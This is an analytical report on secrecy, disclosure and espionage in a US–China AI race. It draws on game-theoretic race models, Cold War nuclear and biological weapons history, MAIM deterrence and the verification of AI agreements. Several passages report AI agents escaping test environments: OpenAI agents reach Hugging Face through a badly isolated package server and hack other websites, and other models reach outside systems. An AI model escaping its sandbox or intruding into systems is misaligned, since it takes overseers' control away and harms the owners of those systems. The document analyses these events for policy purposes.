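1. At first, readers assume that a silent developer has the average score, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 publish, because they are better than that.
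2. The average of the other three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes.
3. The average of the last two is 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and everybody can work out why.

In practice unravelling often stops early because silence can have an innocent explanation, so withholding a bad result isn't always pointless. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad result or no result.

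Suppose five more developers have run the test without getting a clear result, and readers reasonably guess that their models would score 50 on average. If these five stay silent along with the developers who scored 30 and 10, the average score readers expect from a silent developer is about 41. The developer who scored 50 still publishes, but the two with the lowest scores have no reason to publish because silence makes them look better than they are.

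Unravelling also fails if publishing hurts the developer. A developer that explains how well its model attacks networks may help a competitor, so it might keep a good result secret. Unravelling fails too if readers can't check the developer's claims, and they usually can't when nobody outside the company can use the model.

Readers of AI evaluations also disagree about what counts as good news. Investors may welcome a high hacking score that worries a regulator, so if the developer says nothing, a foreign analyst can't easily tell whether it is hiding a weakness from its customers or a strength from its rivals. California requires developers to justify their redactions, which makes the analyst's job a little easier by ruling out some innocent reasons for leaving information out.

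### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

So far the rival has been responding to a threat that stays the same whatever it does. In a race, each side's response also changes what the other side should do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use a simple mathematical model to study this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these assumptions:

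- Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*. A large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that hits everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

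Each team then makes its best choice given what the others do. The safety level, which can't exceed 1, depends on what the teams know:

- If the *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses *s* = *μ* / (*en*).
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses *s* = *Δ* / *e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the next team.

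For two teams, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Range of capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When every team knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level above 0.4, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could choose complete safety without being overtaken.

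*Racing to the Precipice* says in its abstract that more information increases the danger, but in the first row of the table, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. No developer can go back to not knowing its own abilities, so the realistic choice is between private and full knowledge. The paper also notes that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach an agreement.

#### Adding luck

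In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead lets the weaker of two states win by luck. Luck matters less as a parameter called decisiveness rises. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 88% at 20.

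In their model, public knowledge makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below that point. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness passes about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the first satellite, to illustrate the danger of a close race. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the US satellite programme. He then made the programme a priority, and the first US satellite was in orbit four months after Sputnik. Their example of private knowledge is long-range missiles. Soviet boasts convinced the United States that it was behind, and it built missiles faster instead of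 giving up.

These cases illustrate how the theory might work but don't test it. The paper gives one race for each of four combinations of knowledge and distance, and describes the space race as probably less dangerous than many others. The model also takes the information as given, so neither state can decide to publish something or send a spy. A developer therefore can't use the result to decide whether to release a particular finding.

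It is also hard to say how decisive a lead in AI would be. Chinese models have followed US ones by about seven months, and companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, which suggests that a small lead doesn't give a lasting advantage. But if AI systems became good at building their successors, a small lead could grow quickly and matter far more. Each government's beliefs about this also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, even if it disagrees. When Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies needed a "decisive lead", Chinese readers could have treated that as evidence about American thinking, independent of any test score.

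### What states choose to reveal

A state can't deter a rival with a capability the rival doesn't know about, but some capabilities stop working once the rival knows how they work. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) found that states in peacetime are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if they doubt that the rival could counter it.

| | Rival can respond easily | Rival would struggle to respond |
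|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| State has other ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

Their earlier article gives an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

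The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the US Navy's ability to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Long explained the case in a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s the navy kept this ability secret. Tracking the submarines gave Washington a warning of war that it couldn't easily get otherwise, and Washington expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure if they learned about the tracking. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the navy, gave the secret away. The Soviets developed missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

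By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the ability, and this time its admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They thought the Soviets would find it very hard to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the problem. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The Walker case is good evidence that stolen information can change a state's strategy. The information was new, the Soviets believed it, and they had a better place to put their submarines. But the theft may not have been the only cause. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that longer-range missiles also let the Soviet navy follow its old preference for defence, so it might have made the same move later without the spies.

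Long thinks revealing a capability during a crisis is less useful, because the rival may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen sees more uses for it, such as replacing a direct military attack, making a confrontation less risky, or compensating for weakness on the battlefield.

Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Anthropic did something similar when it announced that Mythos could find serious software flaws but withheld most of them. Software makers can repair a single flaw within days of learning about it. But a government that learns only that a model is good at finding flaws has to check all its software, which could take years. By Green and Long's test, the general ability is therefore much safer to reveal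 than the specific flaws.

The comparison has limits, because a company considers its customers and investors as well as its government when it decides what to publish. Competitors who hear that a model can find flaws also learn that it's worth trying to build one.

### "This model is very capable"

A rival that learns about a very capable US model has to estimate how far behind it is. If it thought the two sides were level and now sees a large gap, it may save its money, look for an agreement, or, if it fears defeat enough, take bigger risks to catch up. If what it learns suggests a small gap, the race models predict that both sides will cut more corners.

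Details about how a developer got a result can therefore matter more than the result. Because Mythos's hacking skills came from general progress in coding, a Chinese company making similar progress could conclude that it was closer to matching them than it had thought. A high score with no explanation might have looked like the product of a secret technique and discouraged the company more.

Impressive evidence can also mislead. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships in the Cold War looked more dangerous than American ones, even to people whose opinions mattered. The Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the American ships had better missiles inside the hull. Similarly, a dramatic demonstration of an AI model may impress a minister more than a duller test that is more informative about real attacks.

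Two governments that accept the same test results may still read different intentions into them. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that precautions one side considers reasonable can look aggressive to the other. Chinese complaints about being denied Mythos are an example.

### "This model is unsafe"

A rival's response to news that a US model is unsafe is harder to predict. In the race models, states learn about each other's capabilities but receive no reports on each other's safety. The values that Armstrong and colleagues assign to success and disaster can still be used to work out some possible responses.

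Suppose that enmity is 0.5, meaning that a rival values a safe US win half as much as its own. The rival can either let the US developer win or win the race itself by cutting corners. At first it thinks the US model has a 90% chance of working safely, and its own a 40% chance. Letting the US win is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and winning is worth 0.40, so the rival stands aside. It then steals a report that puts the US model's chance at only 50%. Letting the US win is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the rival races.

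| What the rival concludes | Value of standing aside | Value of winning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is false or exaggerated | 0.45 | 0.40 | Stand aside |
| The Americans are careless, but we aren't | 0.25 | 0.40 | Race |
| Models like this are hard for anyone to control, and our own chance is only 20% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Stand aside |

A report of a problem in an American developer's model makes an American victory in the AI race less attractive, so a rival that feels contempt for the developer's methods has more reason to race. The rival becomes more cautious only if it thinks its own model has the same problem.

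A rival's conclusion about a failure probably depends on what caused it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped through a badly isolated package server, and a foreign engineer could easily think he would have set up the network better. But models from Anthropic and Meta also reached outside systems during tests that summer, which makes it harder to blame one careless team. The strongest evidence would be the rival's own model doing the same in its own laboratory.

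A safety finding can also speed up a race even without contempt, because a developer that delays its model to fix the problem gives the rival time to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of such races, finds that a state that is behind usually avoids using a risky technology until it has caught up, provided it isn't very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. This restraint is less reliable between bitter enemies.

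*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because a state that holds back doesn't escape a disaster that its rival causes. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

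The invented figures show how both could happen. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, somebody always builds the technology. Suppose instead that both sides can stop, and that each values the world as it is at 0.6. In the last row of the table, winning is worth 0.5 to the Americans and 0.2 to the rival, so both would rather stop. But if the Americans expect the rival to build its model anyway, they race, because winning is worth 0.5 to them and letting the rival win is worth only 0.1. To stop, they would need good evidence that the rival had stopped too, which a report on the dangers of their own model can't provide.

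## What do the nuclear and biological weapons programmes show?

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to decide what to hide, what to reveal and what to believe. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from a closely guarded project. Later, American officials deliberately told the Soviets about a way to make nuclear weapons harder to misuse. When President Richard Nixon truthfully announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, much of the Soviet weapons establishment didn't believe him.

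### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, wanted each of them to know only what their job required. The rule worked for most of them. Many of the people who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what it was for only when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

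Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was more open. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought physicists would work faster if they could discuss the whole problem, and Groves reluctantly let the scientific staff hold regular seminars on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and a committed communist, arrived in 1944 with the British delegation. Groves had relied on the British to vet him.

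Fuchs worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, so he needed to know much of the design. He gave his Soviet contacts other people's work as well as his own, according to History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs*, and as the Soviet programme grew they sent him specific questions. He could therefore tell them which methods worked, something Flyorov had been unable to learn from the absence of journal articles. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that he also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb after returning to England in 1946.

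Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, began sending secrets from Los Alamos before Fuchs did. Hall's material was valuable even if it only confirmed what Fuchs delivered, which is how Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs* treats it. Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, suspected that the Americans might be feeding him false information. Hall and Fuchs didn't know about each other, so their matching reports were harder to explain as a trick.

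Compartmentalisation limited what some spies could give away. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, made parts for implosion experiments, and the sketches he passed on were crude. Some Soviet attempts failed altogether, as the historian John Earl Haynes explains in the Nuclear Museum's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*. When security officers saw the chemist Clarence Hiskey with a Soviet agent, the army called him up and posted him to the far north.

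The rule gave little protection against Fuchs, because he had a good reason to see much of what he stole. A check for debts wouldn't have caught him or Hall, since neither spied for money. An AI developer has the same problem with an engineer who must read every jailbreak to repair the filters.

Secrecy also nearly caused a nuclear accident. In his memoirs, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how Oak Ridge was storing large amounts of enriched uranium in solution. The staff didn't know that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction, because nobody had explained the physics to them. The army let Feynman explain the danger to them only after Oppenheimer refused to accept responsibility for the plant's safety otherwise.

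#### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported some estimates that the spies together saved Soviet scientists about two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway similarly judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information.

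Nobody can check these estimates, because they depend on what would have delayed the Soviet project without spies. A uranium shortage delayed it anyway, and stolen documents could not fix that. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and that find alone reportedly saved around a year. Soviet physicists also had a better bomb design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the leadership wanted to copy the American design first because it had already worked.

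The speed of the Soviet project surprised the West. Weeks before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. If the spies saved two years, they account for only about half of the CIA's error. The rest came from underestimating Soviet scientists and industry. In the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, the biologist Max Perutz recalls believing that Stalin first heard of the bomb from President Truman at Potsdam in 1945.

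The theft also changed American policy once Washington knew about it. Codebreakers deciphered a wartime Soviet message that pointed to Fuchs, and he signed a confession in January 1950. Four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession influenced that order, but says the case certainly influenced Truman's next directive on the subject. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, so Washington had to assume that he had given Moscow a head start, although the design discussed there would not have worked.

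A theft from an AI company is unlikely to save a rival as much time. A Chinese developer about seven months behind a US one could hardly gain two years by stealing from it. Stolen documents can't supply the necessary computing power, just as they couldn't supply the uranium. The implosion design also stayed useful for many years, while a jailbreak may stop working within a month.

The Soviet Union also depended on spies more than China does now. It couldn't buy an American bomb and take it apart, whereas anyone abroad who gets hold of an account can question Claude.

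### Telling an enemy about a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The crew can't arm the weapon until a higher authority sends the code. In 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe because it worried that a rogue officer or an ally might use a weapon there without permission.

Locks on American nuclear weapons could not stop a rogue Soviet officer from launching a missile that could kill millions of Americans, so Washington had a selfish reason to help Moscow prevent such a launch. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Washington reportedly offered more help in 1971. That September the two governments signed an agreement to maintain and improve their own precautions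 against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises him as arguing that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation, which may lead each side to expose sensitive information.

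The idea of a coded lock is simple but the engineering is complex, so the risk of sharing the technology depends on how much detail is included.

| What one side tells or gives the other | What the recipient gains | What the giver risks |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon can require a code from a distant commander | An idea that good engineers can develop themselves | Very little, since knowing that a lock exists doesn't open it |
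| How many wrong codes the lock accepts, and what it does then | Useful details of a working design | Some help to anyone who captures a weapon |
| How the lock connects to the arming circuits | A lock that is much harder to bypass | Clues to the warhead's design and to ways around the lock |
| A finished lock for the recipient's own weapons | Protection without years of development | Its design, which the recipient can take apart |

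The last option is risky for the recipient as well. Engineers can't fit a lock to a warhead without knowing how the warhead works, so the recipient has to either reveal its design or fit the lock without help.

The Soviet Union developed its own coded locks. It's unclear how much the American example contributed, because Soviet leaders distrusted their officers and already kept tight control of warheads. They might have built the locks anyway, perhaps later.

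In the 1990s China asked the United States for information about the locks. The Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. American and Chinese weapons laboratories did discuss subjects such as protecting nuclear material, but these exchanges ended in the late 1990s amid accusations, which Beijing denied, that China had stolen warhead designs.

In 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The US government decided that the law didn't allow it to share the locks. The Pakistanis were also wary of the locks, because they suspected that these might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons.

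American scientists helped France, an ally, while saying very little. The French described their work on locks for nuclear weapons, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This revealed less than handing over a design would have, but it required the French to be open about their own designs, which a rival would be less willing to do.

AI developers have already shared the equivalent of the table's first row, since anyone who uses US models can see that they have safeguards. How those safeguards work belongs in the later rows, because sharing it could help a rival get past them. The nuclear case therefore offers little support for the view that AI safety knowledge can be shared at low risk, since the low-risk part is mostly public already.

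Kennedy's officials could also decide the matter for the whole country, and no American company lost a customer because of their decision. An AI company that explained its safeguards to a Chinese developer would give commercial know-how to a competitor.

### A true announcement that Moscow doubted

On 25 November 1969 Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. Over the next three years the United States got rid of its biological agents and munitions while American and foreign journalists watched.

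The Soviet leadership, by contrast, decided to build a large new biological weapons programme some time between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*. The programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or harder to treat, and it continued until after the Soviet Union collapsed. In April 1972 the Soviet government signed the treaty banning such weapons, though its programme already violated it.

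In August 1972 the Soviet health minister and three other officials visited the former American weapons buildings, which were becoming cancer laboratories. The minister complained about the "superficiality" of the tour. The complaint was reasonable, because an empty laboratory doesn't prove that the work has stopped. Soviet officials claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and no tour of a single site could disprove that. Their doubts gained a little support in 1975, when a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in defiance of Nixon's order.

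Soviet officials didn't all see the same evidence, so speaking of a single Soviet belief is misleading. Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, interviewed former weapons scientists. All of them had been required to attend briefings where the KGB told them the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known that the Americans had ended their programme, but may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons. Extreme secrecy made such claims hard to challenge, because very few people knew that the Soviet programme existed, and those who did had little information of their own about the American one.

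### Did American deception encourage the Soviet programme?

While Nixon's government was giving up biological weapons, American counterintelligence was feeding Moscow false information about them.

The best-known of these deceptions, Operation Shocker, concerned nerve gas rather than germs. Starting in 1959, an army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy pretended to spy for Soviet military intelligence under FBI direction. Over two decades he sold the Soviets secrets that American commanders had approved, including more than 4,000 documents on real and invented research into a nerve agent that the Americans thought nobody could turn into a stable weapon. The aim was to waste Soviet chemists' time.

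The journalist David Wise has suggested that the plan backfired by contributing to the Soviet Union's novichok nerve agents. This is possible, but the public record doesn't establish the link, and the Soviet Union had capable chemists and its own reasons to look for new agents.

The United States ran a similar deception about biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that the FBI and the army had been misleading Soviet intelligence about chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent also carried messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identified the agent as Dmitri Polyakov. According to the journalist Erin Blakemore, Polyakov was a Soviet military intelligence officer who served the United States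 for nearly 25 years.

Leitenberg calls the messages "incomprehensibly foolish" and says that other US agencies didn't know about them. American diplomats were therefore negotiating a ban while another part of their government was telling Moscow that the United States would cheat. Compartmentalisation kept the diplomats from learning of the deception and objecting to it, just as it had left Oak Ridge storing uranium dangerously.

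#### How strong is the evidence?

There is good evidence that the biological deception took place, but much less that it affected Soviet decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history but conclude only that it may have reinforced an existing belief.

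Soviet suspicion had older causes. Zilinskas cites a top-secret decree of August 1967 that reviewed the American programme, which was real at the time, and ordered Soviet preparations to match it. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since about 1928, so it hardly needed a false message to start a programme.

Zilinskas also gives an explanation for the new programme that doesn't depend on the deception. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected biochemist, wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West. He apparently persuaded the leadership that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering for weapons. He is supposed to have said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but a single weapon would get full support. His chief military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the old biological programme for years and wanted to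 keep it.

Timing is another problem, because a message that reached Moscow in early 1970 could have influenced a decision in 1971, but one that arrived in 1972 could only have strengthened an existing programme. Moscow still keeps the files closed, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision-makers ever saw the messages.

If the deception mattered, it was most likely in a debate among Soviet officials. Some in the defence ministry wanted to end the old programme because it had achieved little and the country had nuclear weapons. Nixon's decision may have helped them, since the Americans had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful. A secret report that the Americans were continuing would have removed that argument. This is a reasonable guess about how a false message could have had an effect even where most people already believed the worst, but no published document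 confirms it.

Open American publications may have influenced the Soviet biological weapons programme more than the material American agents planted. Several Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that an article and a book by the American scientist Theodor Rosebury, written soon after the Second World War, were the main reason their government expanded its programme in the 1950s. Leitenberg says the Soviet Union apparently also copied bomblets for spreading germs after the Pentagon carelessly published technical details in 1962 and 1972.

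In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Zilinskas believes the article reached Smirnov. In the Soviet Union, such an article in a military journal almost always meant that the authorities approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true in America. Chinese officials could make a similar mistake with a US company's research paper if they assume the company speaks for Washington.

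A foreign analyst who hears that OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their cryptography research is in much the same position as the Soviet health minister in 1972. He can't tell whether the work has stopped or moved to a smaller group, which the NSA's reported request allowed. If he also believes that American intelligence plants false documents about AI, he has reason to doubt even an honest company.

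Unlike the minister, he can gather evidence by testing the models that the companies sell. The scientists in the Soviet programme had no comparable product to test, and many of them still believed in the 1990s that they had only been keeping up with the Americans.

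## Is it safer when rivals can see part of each other's safety work?

The Soviet scientists' mistaken belief that they were only keeping up with the Americans made the United States less safe. If US developers hid everything about their most capable AI models, Chinese planners could make a similar mistake. They would know the models existed but would have to guess at their capabilities. They would probably guess too high, because an official who guesses too low takes the blame if an attack succeeds, while guessing too high only wastes money.

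Complete secrecy would also make accidents more dangerous. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites in 2026, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government that had never heard of agents escaping from a test would hardly believe that the intrusion was an accident. Chinese officials can at least read the reports on the Hugging Face break-in and see that such accidents happen.

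Chinese developers can learn from the same reports how a package server can let agents escape. That helps Americans too, because agents that escape from a laboratory in Hangzhou could break into a company in Ohio. Two governments also can't make a credible agreement to limit dangerous AI if neither can find out whether the other is complying.

These are good arguments against hiding everything, which hardly anyone proposes. It is harder to decide how much a rival should see and whether it should have to ask first.

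### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think some spying helps to keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A state starts a project to build superintelligence and dominate the others.
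2. Its rivals feel threatened whether or not the project goes well. If the state controls the AI, it can dictate to them, and if it loses control, the AI may harm everyone.
3. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.
4. The state expects this, so it doesn't start.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes a ladder of possible attacks on a rival's AI project. At the bottom, spies read the staff's messages and get into their phones. Next come hidden attacks, such as stealing the weights, spoiling the training or making chips fail more often. Above those are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missiles, then a wider conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that missiles would probably be unnecessary and that no state could protect such a project completely. An underground data centre, they argue, would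 take three to five times as long to build as a normal one and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

This threat works only if a state knows what its rivals are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance. A state's spies flag about 90% of these, but also about 10% of the harmless projects. Inspections would cut that 10% to 2%.

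| Source of information | Alarms about real bids | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| Spies and inspections | 45 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 70% |

A very frightened state might attack any project that it thought had at least a 4% chance of being a bid for dominance. If it knew nothing, it would put the chance at 5% for every project and attack all 1,000. Espionage would prevent 860 of those attacks, because the chance falls to about 0.6% for a project when spies raise no alarm about it.

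A calmer state that would attack only if it were more than 50% sure has the opposite problem. An alarm from its spies makes it only 32% sure, so it never attacks, and its threat deters nobody. It needs inspections too before it can act on an alarm.

MAIM conflicts with some of the usual advice on security. Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to keep model weights away from terrorists and "small pariah states", but they want the superpowers to remain able to reach each other's projects. They suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. On RAND's scale, this would mean defences that stop criminals but not the best intelligence services. However, North Korea's hackers are much more capable than most criminals, and a company can't leave a gap that only China can use. A spy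 who gets in to check that a project is harmless may also copy it.

### Would the threat keep the peace?

From outside, a bid for dominance through AI may look like ordinary commercial training, whereas everybody recognises a nuclear explosion. *Superintelligence Strategy* identifies letting AI systems do all of the research on their successors as especially dangerous. A company could hand over this work gradually, and satellites wouldn't detect it. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, while a state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act on a forecast.

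The paper answers that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. It also suggests that an AI system could inspect a facility and report only whether it complied, though it calls this idea speculative.

Wrong intelligence is a more serious problem, because under MAIM a project is in danger if even one rival thinks it is unacceptable. If three rivals watched the same harmless project, and each independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 27%. Their mistakes might not be independent, though, since all three could read the same boast by a chief executive trying to impress investors. Somebody could also plant a false document to provoke an attack on a competitor.

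Partly hidden progress may be more dangerous than either openness or complete secrecy. A state that has seen part of a rival's project and expects to lose sight of it soon has a reason to strike now. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that even rumours of fortification could cause this fear. Besides the understandings against fortification, they propose that states put data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of attack, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Those measures would limit the damage from an early strike but do little to reduce the incentive to launch one.

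*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it, and that there is always someone who hasn't heard of it. It says this kind of deterrence is probably temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making powerful AI easier to build. Hendrycks and his co-authors largely agree with the second point. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use the time to set up inspections. They also deny advocating attacks, and say MAIM describes the situation superpowers are already in.

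That last claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a threat deters only people who know about it, and the public accounts of the US–China talks in autumn 2026 don't mention sabotage. Hidden attacks are especially poor deterrents, since a developer whose model turns out worse than expected may blame its own engineers.

Not all critics want to abandon deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also raises the danger of escalation, and that deterrence has the advantage of leaving more time for safety research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) expresses considerable uncertainty about whether a deterrence system would be stable, but suggests that states could make it more stable by improving their ability to both monitor and sabotage rivals' AI projects.

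MAIM's best argument is that a frightened state with no information is dangerous, which is true even if nobody sabotages anything. Spying is an unreliable way to get that information, because spies may misunderstand what they find or get caught. Agreed inspections could give the same reassurance with less risk, if the two sides could settle what the inspectors may look at.

### What would an inspector have to see?

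*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check three kinds of claim about each other's AI. The last column of this table is partly inferred from the methods the paper describes.

| Claim | How a rival could check it | What the check might expose |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI chips are where we say they are" | Inspectors count the chips and install cameras, or the chips report their own location | The layout of the building and its guards, or only a rough location if the chips report |
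| "We aren't doing a very large training run" | The owner keeps a register of what the chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work | Training methods and code |
| "The model you tested is the one we use" | Protected hardware compares the two models' code and weights | Very little if the hardware is secure, otherwise the weights and the test questions |

The second claim is the hardest to check without seeing a great deal. Suppose two governments banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days. That is about 8% of the centre's 876 million chip-hours a year, so its owner would have to account for more than 92% of them to rule out a secret run. If the owner had ten such centres and could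 spread the run across all of them, it would have to account for over 99%.

An inspector who checked 99% of a company's computing by hand would learn about almost everything the company did. Scher and Thiergart therefore look for ways to limit what people see. The sample could run in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, but they call this "a tall order". A secure processor beside each chip could compare the chip's memory with what the owner declared. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years.

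They consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the weights, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the world. Customers would still get their answers, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. The inspectors would need to keep watching the cables, but they wouldn't need to read any code.

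Most of the methods in the study weren't ready when it appeared, and Scher and Thiergart expected them to need years of research. They point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement made soon would therefore have to rely more on foreign inspectors walking around data centres, which would make secrets harder to keep. For example, inspectors could learn the location of cooling equipment, a likely target for sabotage.

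Interviews can also expose secrets. Scher and Thiergart think staff interviews and programmes that protect whistleblowers are likely to work well and could check many kinds of claim. But an intelligence service would welcome official permission to question a rival's engineers, and a skilled interviewer can learn a lot from which questions make them hesitate.

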